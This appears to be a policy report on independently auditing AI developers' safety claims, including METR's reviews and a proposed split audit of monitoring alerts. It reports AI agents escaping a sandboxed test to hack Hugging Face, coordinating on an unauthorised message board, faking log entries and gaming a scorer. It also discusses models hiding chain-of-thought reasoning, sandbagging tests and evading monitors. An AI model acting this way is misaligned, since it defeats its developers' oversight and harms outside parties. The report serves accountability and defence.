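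The levels are a useful way to describe an audit, but they mostly cover its access and effort. The lists of what each level can detect come from the researchers' judgement, so an AAL-2 audit has no known detection rate. Several of the researchers work for organisations that assess AI systems and might gain from more demand for audits. The researchers acknowledge that auditors can be unreliable too, and propose a public body, modelled on the PCAOB, to inspect them.

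The Illinois Act sets no minimum assurance level. It requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but such standards hardly exist yet for AI safety. A cautious auditor could interpret the Act as requiring something like AAL-2, while another might only read the developer's documents for a few weeks.

### Checking whether a developer follows its own framework

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by May 2025. Homewood and colleagues propose compliance reviews, in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its framework. They distinguish these from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework is good enough. A company that promised very little could pass a compliance review every year without being safe.

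The reviewer first has to decide what counts as compliance. Suppose a framework promises that the company will test every model for dangerous abilities before release. A reviewer could ask whether the company did this, or could break the promise into specific checks, called controls. For example, the test must be dated before the release, the tested version must match the released one, and someone with the authority to delay the release must have read the results. Two reviewers with the same list of controls are more likely to reach the same answer, so their findings would be easier to compare in a split audit.

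Homewood and colleagues suggest three versions of the review:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Large accounting firm | Accounting firm and AI evaluation firm | Accounting firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Published documents and organisation charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also technical systems and evidence of daily practice |
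| Method | Framework as written | Short list of controls | Full list of controls |
| Public disclosure | That a review took place | Overall result | Summary report |
| If the company falls short | No delay to any plans | Delay certain actions until a few key areas comply | Delay certain actions until key areas comply |
| Timing | Occasional | Yearly | Yearly |

The minimalist version would do almost nothing for the public. A company could announce that an accounting firm had reviewed it, without saying what the firm found, and release its next model on schedule. The audit might still help managers who want to know whether their own staff follow the rules. Illinois will require yearly audits and more disclosure than even the comprehensive version, but the Act does not require a developer to delay a release if an auditor finds a problem.

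Reviews can create new security risks. Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to reach customer data at the bank Capital One. They also cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. Neither example shows how often reviewers cause leaks, because the first is a single case and the study covered third parties of all kinds. But a stolen AI model could be worth billions, so developers have a legitimate reason to restrict what reviewers can copy, though they can also use that reason to hide embarrassing records.

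Some staff will write less down if they expect an outside reviewer to read it. Others may speak more freely, since research in other industries has found that employees sometimes tell auditors about problems they had not reported to senior managers. Private interviews are therefore valuable, especially if the company can't choose who attends.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has examined several matters on which developers also published reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's claim that two of Anthropic's models posed very little risk of sabotage. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR carried out with Redwood Research, another research organisation, covered part of the Hugging Face incident.

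| | Anthropic, 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About ten weeks, from first draft to publication | Six days at OpenAI, over three visits |
| Main evidence | Unredacted report, internal documents and answers to questions | About 1,300 records of agents' work and over 70,000 of their messages and files |
| Staff | One interview to check the company's answers, plus calls | Conversations with nine researchers |
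| Payment | Not stated | None, but about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models |
| Developer's control over the text | Could review it before publication; changed nothing | Could redact anything non-public; also gave feedback |

Sabotage here means a model acting against its developer's wishes in ways that help cause a later catastrophe, for example by tampering with the training of its successors. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 was too unreliable at long, complex tasks to do this, could not hide its reasoning while attempting them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR agreed with the first argument, mostly agreed with the other two, and accepted the conclusion that the risk was low.

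METR's final review listed nine minor and three significant disagreements. Two of the significant ones were about whether Anthropic would notice a model with bad intentions. Anthropic thought such a model would have to plan its deception in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, where monitors could see it. METR replied that training might have taught the model to leave out such thoughts without planning to. For similar reasons, the model might recognise Anthropic's tests and behave well only during them.

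The third significant disagreement was about missing information. Anthropic had rated some kinds of sabotage as too complex for the model without explaining how it judged their complexity. METR pointed out that the complexity depends on the company's precautions. If nobody checks the data used to train the next model, for example, even a simple model might be able to corrupt it.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. Anthropic revised its report in response to many of them, so the published documents agree more than the two sides did at first. Measuring how reliable Anthropic's self-assessment was would require the first drafts. Even those would not be independent assessments, because METR began with Anthropic's report.

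METR's most useful contribution may have been a question about how Anthropic trained its model. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not rewarded or punished the contents of the model's chain of thought. Such training can teach a model to write harmless-looking reasoning. Anthropic at first described the amount of this training as negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This suggests that Anthropic had not looked hard enough the first time, although other explanations are possible.

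METR checked some of Anthropic's other answers by interviewing staff who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could also contact other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person and found no substantial inconsistencies. If one in five employees had known that an answer was false, a randomly chosen employee would have had an 80% chance of not knowing about it, and volunteers are not a random sample.

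METR did not repeat Anthropic's tests for the review, though it had earlier measured the length of software tasks that Claude models could complete. It considered testing Anthropic's monitors on its own collection of model misbehaviour, but after talking to Anthropic's researchers it decided that the examples were too different from what the monitors were meant to detect. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models. By Brundage and colleagues' definitions, the review had access to internal documents, as in AAL-2, but relied on the company's word almost as much as an AAL-1 review would.

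The review had lower stakes than a real approval decision. Anthropic (2025) described it as a pilot of a possible accountability process, and the company's policy did not require the risk report for this model. If METR had strongly disagreed, Anthropic could have kept selling the model without breaking its own rules.

METR also read Anthropic's report with and without its redactions, judged the redactions reasonable on balance, and confirmed that the public version marked every cut. The public can't compare the two versions, so the redacted reports that Illinois will require would be more credible if the auditor stated publicly whether the cuts had removed anything important.

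The arrangement has continued with a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed versions of Anthropic's report on the model from 11 February and 3 March 2026. It published both reviews, with an appendix on the differences between them, which makes it easier for outsiders to see what changed between the two versions.

### Two reports on the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test of hacking skill that should have isolated them from the internet and from one another. On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood were assessing the agents' behaviour. OpenAI and METR both published reports on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report had 37 pages and METR's had 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

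METR's report was longer than OpenAI's but covered much less of what happened. OpenAI set the questions and the dates, and METR looked mostly at 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) runs from mid-May, when agents first left messages for each other, to the company's response after it detected the activity on 19 July. METR's scope excluded the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation and its planned fixes.

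Some of the most damaging facts were outside METR's scope. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warnings. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing this, but METR did not check whether it had disclosed everything. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its main findings, but OpenAI hired those advisers itself.

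The two reports largely agree on the period they both cover. METR attributed about 95% of the agents to the internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released to the public. OpenAI also named the internal model as the main cause. Both reports found that many agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from those 198.

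The reports differ more on motive. OpenAI said a primary driver of the incident was agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked. This is partly a difference of emphasis, because OpenAI also reported that most agents already had the right answer. They wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it. The motive affects the remedy because better protection for the answers would not have stopped agents that already had them. Giving agents an acceptable way to abandon an impossible task might have helped more.

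METR's first set of records shows why an outsider needs some control over the sample. OpenAI first gave METR a flagged pool of about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Each transcript records what a single agent did and thought. After METR objected that the set was incomplete, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set.

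METR then tested whether the larger set was complete. It drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. By the rule of three, finding a transcript for all 100 messages would put the missing share below about 3%. Other auditors could use the same method whenever a company keeps two sets of records, for example by sampling computing jobs from a billing log and looking for the matching test reports.

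Even a complete set of records might have been unreliable, because the agents had experimented with falsifying them. METR estimated that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all of them small tests as far as it could tell. It found no sign that agents had deleted evidence, but could not rule it out. OpenAI and METR used the same records, so any successful deletion would have misled both. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if each had collected its own data.

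The analysis had a similar weakness. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so three people could not read them all in six days. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating, to find and summarise important passages. METR found that it had overlooked a large amount of data and, in one case, had failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled the investigators. Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would have been a useful check, although OpenAI might not have wanted to share its transcripts with a competitor.

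METR's and OpenAI's reports were not fully independent of each other. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, but OpenAI saw METR's drafts, commented on their tone and emphasis, and used the findings in its own analysis. OpenAI could therefore have matched its account to METR's. OpenAI also limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report had contained over 100. METR stated that no redaction had removed anything important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise.

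Unlike the Gujarat auditors, who risked losing their next fee, METR accepted no fee, but it still depended on OpenAI's goodwill for future access. It acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. METR said this concern had influenced its judgement when drafting and editing, though it stood by its conclusions.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and suggested that the law should require this after serious incidents. METR had asked for less. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies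 to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

The Illinois Act would not guarantee either. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but most of its definition covers only events that cause deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage. The Hugging Face incident caused no known injuries. Another part of the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The incident might qualify under that part, but only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Even then, OpenAI would only have to give the date, the reasons the incident qualified and a short description. The Act does not require anyone outside the company to investigate the cause.

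## How a split audit of AI safety claims could work

Nobody seems to have tried a split audit on an AI developer. The design below is based on the earlier cases, and no regulator or evaluator has proposed it. It takes random assignment from the Norway experiment and back-checks from the Gujarat experiment, and adds the flagged pool that both lacked. All its numbers are invented.

Suppose a developer uses AI agents internally to write code and run experiments. Monitoring software raises an alert when an agent does something suspicious, such as trying to reach a blocked website. An employee examines the alert and closes it with a short note. The developer claims that its staff properly review every serious alert.

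The claim matters because a neglected alert can be an early sign of something worse. At OpenAI, a team saw an agent using the unauthorised message board about six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face.

### From 2,000 alerts to two sets of findings

Before anyone can check the claim, the developer and the evaluator have to agree on what "properly" means. Brundage and colleagues observe that outsiders have rarely verified specific claims by developers, partly because the claims were too vague. Here the two sides could write down four controls: an employee must have opened the agent's transcript, done so within 24 hours, written a closing note that matches the transcript, and told a manager if the agent got around a restriction. An alert that fails any of these counts as mishandled.

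At the end of the quarter, the log contains 2,000 serious alerts, all closed. The evaluator runs a flagging model on the log and picks out 200 alerts that staff seem to have closed too easily. For example, someone may have closed 30 alerts in ten minutes with the same note, or closed one a day before the same agent triggered another. For the first audit, the evaluator would start with simple rules that look for patterns like these, because there are no earlier findings to train a model on.

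A random draw then gives 100 of the flagged alerts to the developer's reviewers and 100 to the evaluator. The developer should use reviewers who did not close these alerts. The evaluator also receives 150 alerts drawn at random from the 1,800 that nobody flagged. Its staff should see all 250 mixed together, so that they don't look harder at the flagged ones. Both sides file their findings before either sees the other's.

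The developer's reviewers find four mishandled alerts among their 100, and the evaluator finds 16 among its flagged 100. The gap is 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 3.9 to 20.1, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The developer's reviewers report a quarter as many mishandled alerts as the evaluator, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from 9% to 72%. The audit is good evidence that the developer's reviewers miss or leave out problems, but it can't show precisely how many.

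A pool of 200 alerts is only just large enough. By the power formula, each side needs about 95 alerts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the developer's rate of 4% and the evaluator's 16%. If the developer's rate were 8%, each side would need about 255 alerts, more than the whole pool.

The evaluator can also estimate the number of mishandled alerts for the whole quarter. A rate of 16% implies 32 in the pool. The evaluator finds three among the 150 unflagged alerts it checks, or 2%, which implies another 36 among all 1,800 unflagged alerts. The total is about 68, or 3.4% of all serious alerts. The estimate of 36 is less certain than the 32, because three findings are compatible with anything from about 12 to 103 mishandled alerts outside the pool.

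A single mishandled alert would disprove the claim that staff properly review every alert. The 3.4% figure is more useful because a regulator can compare it with the next quarter's, or with another developer's if both define a serious alert the same way.

The evaluator can back-check the developer's half at any time, because stored alerts don't change between visits as a factory's emissions do. If that half also contained 16 mishandled alerts and the developer reported four, the other 12 are among the 96 it passed. An evaluator that rereads 30 of those 96 at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one. Each disagreement concerns a particular alert, so the two sides can open it together and see whether the reviewer misunderstood a control, hurried or ignored something obvious.

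The contract should set the consequences of a gap in advance. For example, if the interval for the gap excludes zero, the contract could require the developer to pay for a full review of the flagged pool and for a random sample twice as large in the next quarter.

### Who controls the log, the flags and the draw

The developer's computers create the alerts, but the developer should not hold the only copy of the log. If it did, it could reclassify 25 of the pool's 32 mishandled alerts as minor before the audit began. The evaluator would then expect to find three or four mishandled alerts, instead of 16, among its 100 flagged alerts, and any gap would be too small to detect.

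To prevent this, the monitoring software could send each alert to the evaluator as soon as it appears. If the content is too sensitive, the software could instead send a digital fingerprint, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the record. Brundage and colleagues consider tamper-evident records of everything a developer does infeasible for now, but protecting one log of 2,000 alerts is a much smaller task.

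A complete log of alerts still leaves out whatever the monitoring software missed. The developer could improve its figures by making the software less sensitive, so the evaluator should also sample both alerts the developer rated as minor and agent sessions that triggered no alert.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer's offices but for an outside organisation, would be well placed to do this. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to give such evaluators "employee-like" privileges, but there have already been tensions over what they can publish.

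The evaluator must also run the flagging model, because whoever chooses the pool of cases can fill it with harmless ones. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts for METR was incomplete, whatever the reason. If a developer handed over 200 alerts of which only four were mishandled, each side would have about two to find, and a careless team would report almost the same rate of mishandling as a careful one.

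Finally, suppose the developer ran the draw and kept 26 of the 32 mishandled alerts for itself. If its reviewers reported six of them, and the evaluator found all six of its own, both would report 6% and nobody would notice the other 20. A regulator could run the draw instead. If there is no regulator, the two sides could agree to use a public random number, such as a state lottery result drawn after the log closes.

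### Which safety claims suit the design

The design needs many similar records and a clear rule for judging each one. Some safety claims meet this condition and others don't:

| Claim | What there is to check | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Staff properly review serious alerts | Thousands of alerts | Divided form, with back-checks |
| Only authorised staff can copy a model | Thousands of access requests | Divided form, with back-checks |
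| Published test results are accurate | Dozens of tests | Duplicate form on a random sample |
| Staff report every serious incident | A few incidents a year | Full review |
| A new model is below a danger threshold | One judgement | Two separate assessments |

Sampling is a poor way to check rare and serious events. If a developer had five incidents in a year and concealed the cause of one, an evaluator that examined two at random would miss it 60% of the time. The evaluator should examine all five and search for any incidents the developer didn't report.

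The judgement that a new model is not dangerous can't be divided. A regulator could let the developer assess one model and an evaluator the next, but it would take years to get enough models to compare, and the models would differ too much. Instead, the developer and an evaluator should both assess the same model and submit their conclusions separately. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI, goes further in its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It asks developers to embed several evaluators and let them publish how their conclusions differ from one another and from those of the company's employees.

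Two danger assessments that agree are weaker evidence than two matching sets of 100 findings. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very hard to make test results informative about anything beyond the test's settings. Both teams could therefore be wrong in the same way. An audit of alerts is less vulnerable to this problem because it checks what employees did last quarter, while a danger assessment has to predict what a model will do in new conditions.

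### Conflicts of interest and the AEF-1 standard

All of this assumes that the evaluator wants to find problems. Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI models, founded the AI Evaluator Forum, which published AEF-1, the first standard for outside evaluations of the most capable AI systems. Transluce's *Governance* page dates the standard to 4 December 2025.

As Brundage and colleagues describe it, AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer, and bars payment that depends on the results. It also covers disclosure of who did an evaluation, what they examined, and how the developer limited access and publication. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions that METR's staff contributed to the standard, so evaluators helped write the rules for their own profession. This is common in other professions, but it is a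 reason to ask what the rules leave out.

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can choose a lenient one. Random assignment, the remedy used in Gujarat, would remove that choice. Brundage and colleagues also recommend standard contract terms, so that a developer can't seek out an evaluator that will accept less access. Random assignment would sacrifice some expertise, because evaluators specialise. SecureBio works on biological risks, for example, and Apollo Research on deception by AI models. A regulator would have to draw from the few organisations that can judge the claim, and a developer would have to explain its systems to each newly assigned evaluator.

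Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that even if fees are banned from depending on the findings, the evaluator still hopes the firm will hire it again. They list other possible sources of payment, including insurers, a pool run by a regulator, and an industry levy.

Each arrangement has a drawback. An insurer wants an accurate estimate of the losses it covers, but has less reason to care about a catastrophe far larger than its policy. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that developers would pay into, with the first money coming through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. A common fund would make an evaluator less dependent on any one client, but if the industry body also ran it, developers would jointly control the money. There is little evidence on which arrangement works best. The Gujarat experiment tested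 a central pool, but together with three other changes.

Charitable funding avoids fees but can shift the conflict of interest to the donors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of the forum's twelve members belong to a network that grew with money from the effective altruism movement and has close ties to AI companies. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman adds that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in those companies. Publishing the donors' holdings would be an easy remedy, though some donors might stop giving to avoid disclosure.

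Some professions also limit the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. This limit would be hard to apply to AI because there are few potential clients: only twelve companies had published safety frameworks by May 2025. If all its clients paid the same, an evaluator would need seven to stay below 15% and eleven to stay below 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher, or that evaluators could also work for smaller AI companies.

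An evaluator that sells advice to a developer has reason to be lenient, because it wants to keep the consulting contract and may have to judge its own advice. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, Arthur Andersen audited it and also earned large consulting fees from it. In its open letter, the forum therefore asks that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developer.

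A rule about commercial business may not cover unpaid advice. METR, for example, has helped AI companies develop their safety policies, according to its progress report. An organisation that helped write a policy may be slow to conclude that the policy doesn't work, even if the help was unpaid. A stricter rule would make evaluators choose between advising a developer and auditing it, and developers would lose some of the best advice available.

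**Equity.** Many experts on advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the developer they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. They would not exclude every shareholder, because that might leave too few qualified people. Experts can't always sell their shares, since many developers are private and former employees can't easily find a buyer at short notice. Holding shares through an index fund creates a milder conflict of interest, and the field has no detailed rules for this yet.

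An evaluator's employee may be reluctant to criticise former colleagues at a developer, or may hope for a job there. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period for moves in either direction. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He illustrates the gaps with an invented evaluator who has given his shares in a company to his sister and receives a job offer from her during the evaluation.

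A long cooling-off period would keep out many of the people who best understand how a developer works. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees join as subcontractors with a narrow technical task while someone else leads the audit. They concede that the lead auditor could lead in name only while the subcontractor runs the audit, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing. In the alert audit, a former employee could explain what the log's codes mean without deciding which alerts were mishandled.

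An evaluator that takes no fee can still depend on the developer's goodwill for continued access, as METR did with OpenAI. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who can examine their models, and researchers who probe them risk losing access or facing legal threats. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't address this dependence, and he is probably right, because a standard for evaluators doesn't oblige developers to give them access again.

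A law or a multi-year contract could guarantee an evaluator access regardless of its findings. Brundage and colleagues also propose safe harbours, which protect people who test AI systems in good faith from lawsuits and account suspensions. Developers could promise this protection in their contracts without waiting for a law. But a badly drafted safe harbour could leave nobody liable for harm that an audit should have prevented, and guaranteed access could make it harder to remove an evaluator that does poor work.

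If a developer withholds records without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an adverse conclusion. In the alert audit, any alert that the developer refuses to show could count as mishandled. Privacy law might sometimes justify a refusal, so the two sides would need an arbitrator.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. A contract could list the topics that employees may discuss with the evaluator.

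### Too few qualified auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of advanced AI. The Frontier Model Forum likewise finds that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to obtain independent evaluations only as far as they can find qualified evaluators, so companies can use the shortage as an excuse for not obtaining them. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about what qualifications evaluators should have.

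The alert audit needs fewer specialists than a danger assessment. For each developer, the evaluator examines 280 alerts each quarter, including the 30 back-checks. At two hours per alert, this takes 560 hours, slightly more than one person can work in a quarter, so auditing twelve developers would take about 13 people. Two hours may be optimistic, because some transcripts are extremely long. If each alert took a full day, the audits would take about 52 people, a large share of those now in the field.

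Accounting firms could do the parts of the audit that don't require an AI expert, such as checking whether somebody opened a transcript within 24 hours. Judging whether the closing note matches the transcript does require technical knowledge. Brundage and colleagues suggest training graduate students and other academics for such tasks and creating a formal qualification for auditors. Rushing this expansion would be risky, because an inexperienced evaluator that missed half the mishandled alerts would make the developer look twice as reliable as it is.

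### Confidential records

Alerts can contain unreleased research and customers' data, and a developer has reason to worry about an evaluator that also works for its competitors. Buyers in company takeovers handle a similar problem with a "clean team", whose members see the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions those secrets could influence. Evaluators could use clean teams too. They could also work at the developer's offices on monitored computers, or divide the records so that no single person sees everything.

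The public can compare the two sides' results without seeing any of the alerts. It needs only the number of alerts each side examined, the number each found mishandled, the controls, and an account of how the lots were drawn. The evaluator can keep its notes on individual alerts private and show them to a regulator if the developer disputes the result.

If the secure room is in the developer's building, the developer may be able to see which alerts the evaluator opens. It could then prepare explanations or work out which signs the flagging model uses. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure environments that also prevent the developer from observing the tests. One such system, PySyft, lets outsiders analyse data without receiving a copy. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it on secure hardware, but so far only with small systems that were not in ordinary use.

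### Models that behave differently when tested

A model that recognises a test might hide what it can do. This is less of a problem for the alert audit because it uses records of the agents' ordinary work, and neither the agents nor the employees who closed the alerts knew which records an evaluator would later draw. An agent might still behave well only when it detected the monitoring software, and then there would be no alert to examine. Agents could also tamper with the log, as some in the Hugging Face incident practised doing, which is another reason to store a copy where they can't reach it.

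Tests of what a model can do are more vulnerable because the model can deliberately fail them. If it fails the same questions for the developer and the evaluator, their results will match, and the duplicate form will make a false result look more reliable. The evaluator should therefore use different methods from the developer's. For example, it could retrain a copy of the model to bring out hidden abilities, or examine the model's internal workings as well as its answers.

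Developers can spoil a test, deliberately or accidentally, by training on its questions. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to keep an evaluator's questions or train models on them without permission. Evaluators can add unusual marker text to the questions and later check whether a new model has learned it.

An evaluator that uses an AI model to reread the alerts should avoid the developer's own models, which METR relied on in the Hugging Face investigation. It should also have people read a random sample of the alerts the model clears.

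### Developers that learn the audit schedule

A developer that knows when an audit is coming can behave well just long enough to pass. Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated this problem in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*. Their imaginary firm reports a compliance figure in each of 12 rounds, representing six years of half-yearly reports. The true figure drifts slightly at random between rounds. In each round, the firm chooses what to report and how large a sample to base it on, normally 1,000 cases.

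The auditor checks only some rounds. When it does, it learns the true figure and flags the report if the difference exceeds the margin of error for the firm's sample. Burnat and Davidson tested five ways of gaming the reports against five audit policies and ran each combination 30 times. With an audit in every third round, on dates that the firm knew, the results were as follows:

| What the firm does | Average rounds before detection |
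|---|---|
| Adds 5 points to every report | 2.0 |
| Makes five estimates and reports the highest | 2.7 |
| Reports the figure from two rounds earlier | 6.4 |
| Uses a smaller sample and adds 5 points when its figure is poor | Never detected |
| Adds 5 points only in rounds without an audit | Never detected |

The firm in the last row went undetected under all five policies. Under one policy, the auditor chose four rounds to audit at random, but this didn't help because it announced them in advance. Under another, the auditor would audit every later round once it found a suspicious gap, but it never found one because the firm was honest in the scheduled rounds.

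Burnat and Davidson then kept the random dates secret. A firm that added 5 points to every report was now caught in all 30 runs, after 1.3 rounds on average. A firm that reported honestly only on the dates it guessed would be audited was also caught every time, after 2.1 rounds on average. The number of audits had not changed, so the difference was due to secrecy.

Secret dates would be less effective against occasional cheating. With four audits in 12 rounds, a firm that falsified a single report would escape detection two times out of three.

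The firm that used a smaller sample escaped detection for a different reason. At a true figure near 50%, the margin of error is about 3 points for 1,000 cases and 10 points for 100. A 5-point misstatement is therefore detectable with 1,000 cases but not with 100, however often the auditor checks. Only a policy that flagged every report based on fewer than 500 cases caught this firm, and it would also flag an honest firm that had few cases to report.

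The benchmark shows that these weaknesses exist in principle, but it can't show how common they are, because the data are synthetic and Burnat and Davidson chose some of the numbers to make the tricks work. The simulated firms gain nothing from cheating and lose nothing when caught, so the results can't show which strategy a real developer would prefer. The simulated auditor always learns the exact truth, which no real evaluator does.

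Both weaknesses could affect the alert audit. If the evaluator always examined the last quarter of the year, the developer could assign extra reviewers from October to December. An evaluator that reports once a year, as Illinois will require, could instead choose a quarter at random after the year ends, or draw alerts from all four quarters.

A developer could also shrink the sample by classifying fewer alerts as serious. With 20 flagged alerts on each side, the interval around the same 12-point gap would run from about -6 to 30 points, so the audit would be inconclusive. The contract could set a minimum number of alerts and let the evaluator make up any shortfall with alerts the developer rated as minor. This would do little harm to a developer whose agents really had caused fewer serious alerts, because the extra alerts should be easy to handle properly.
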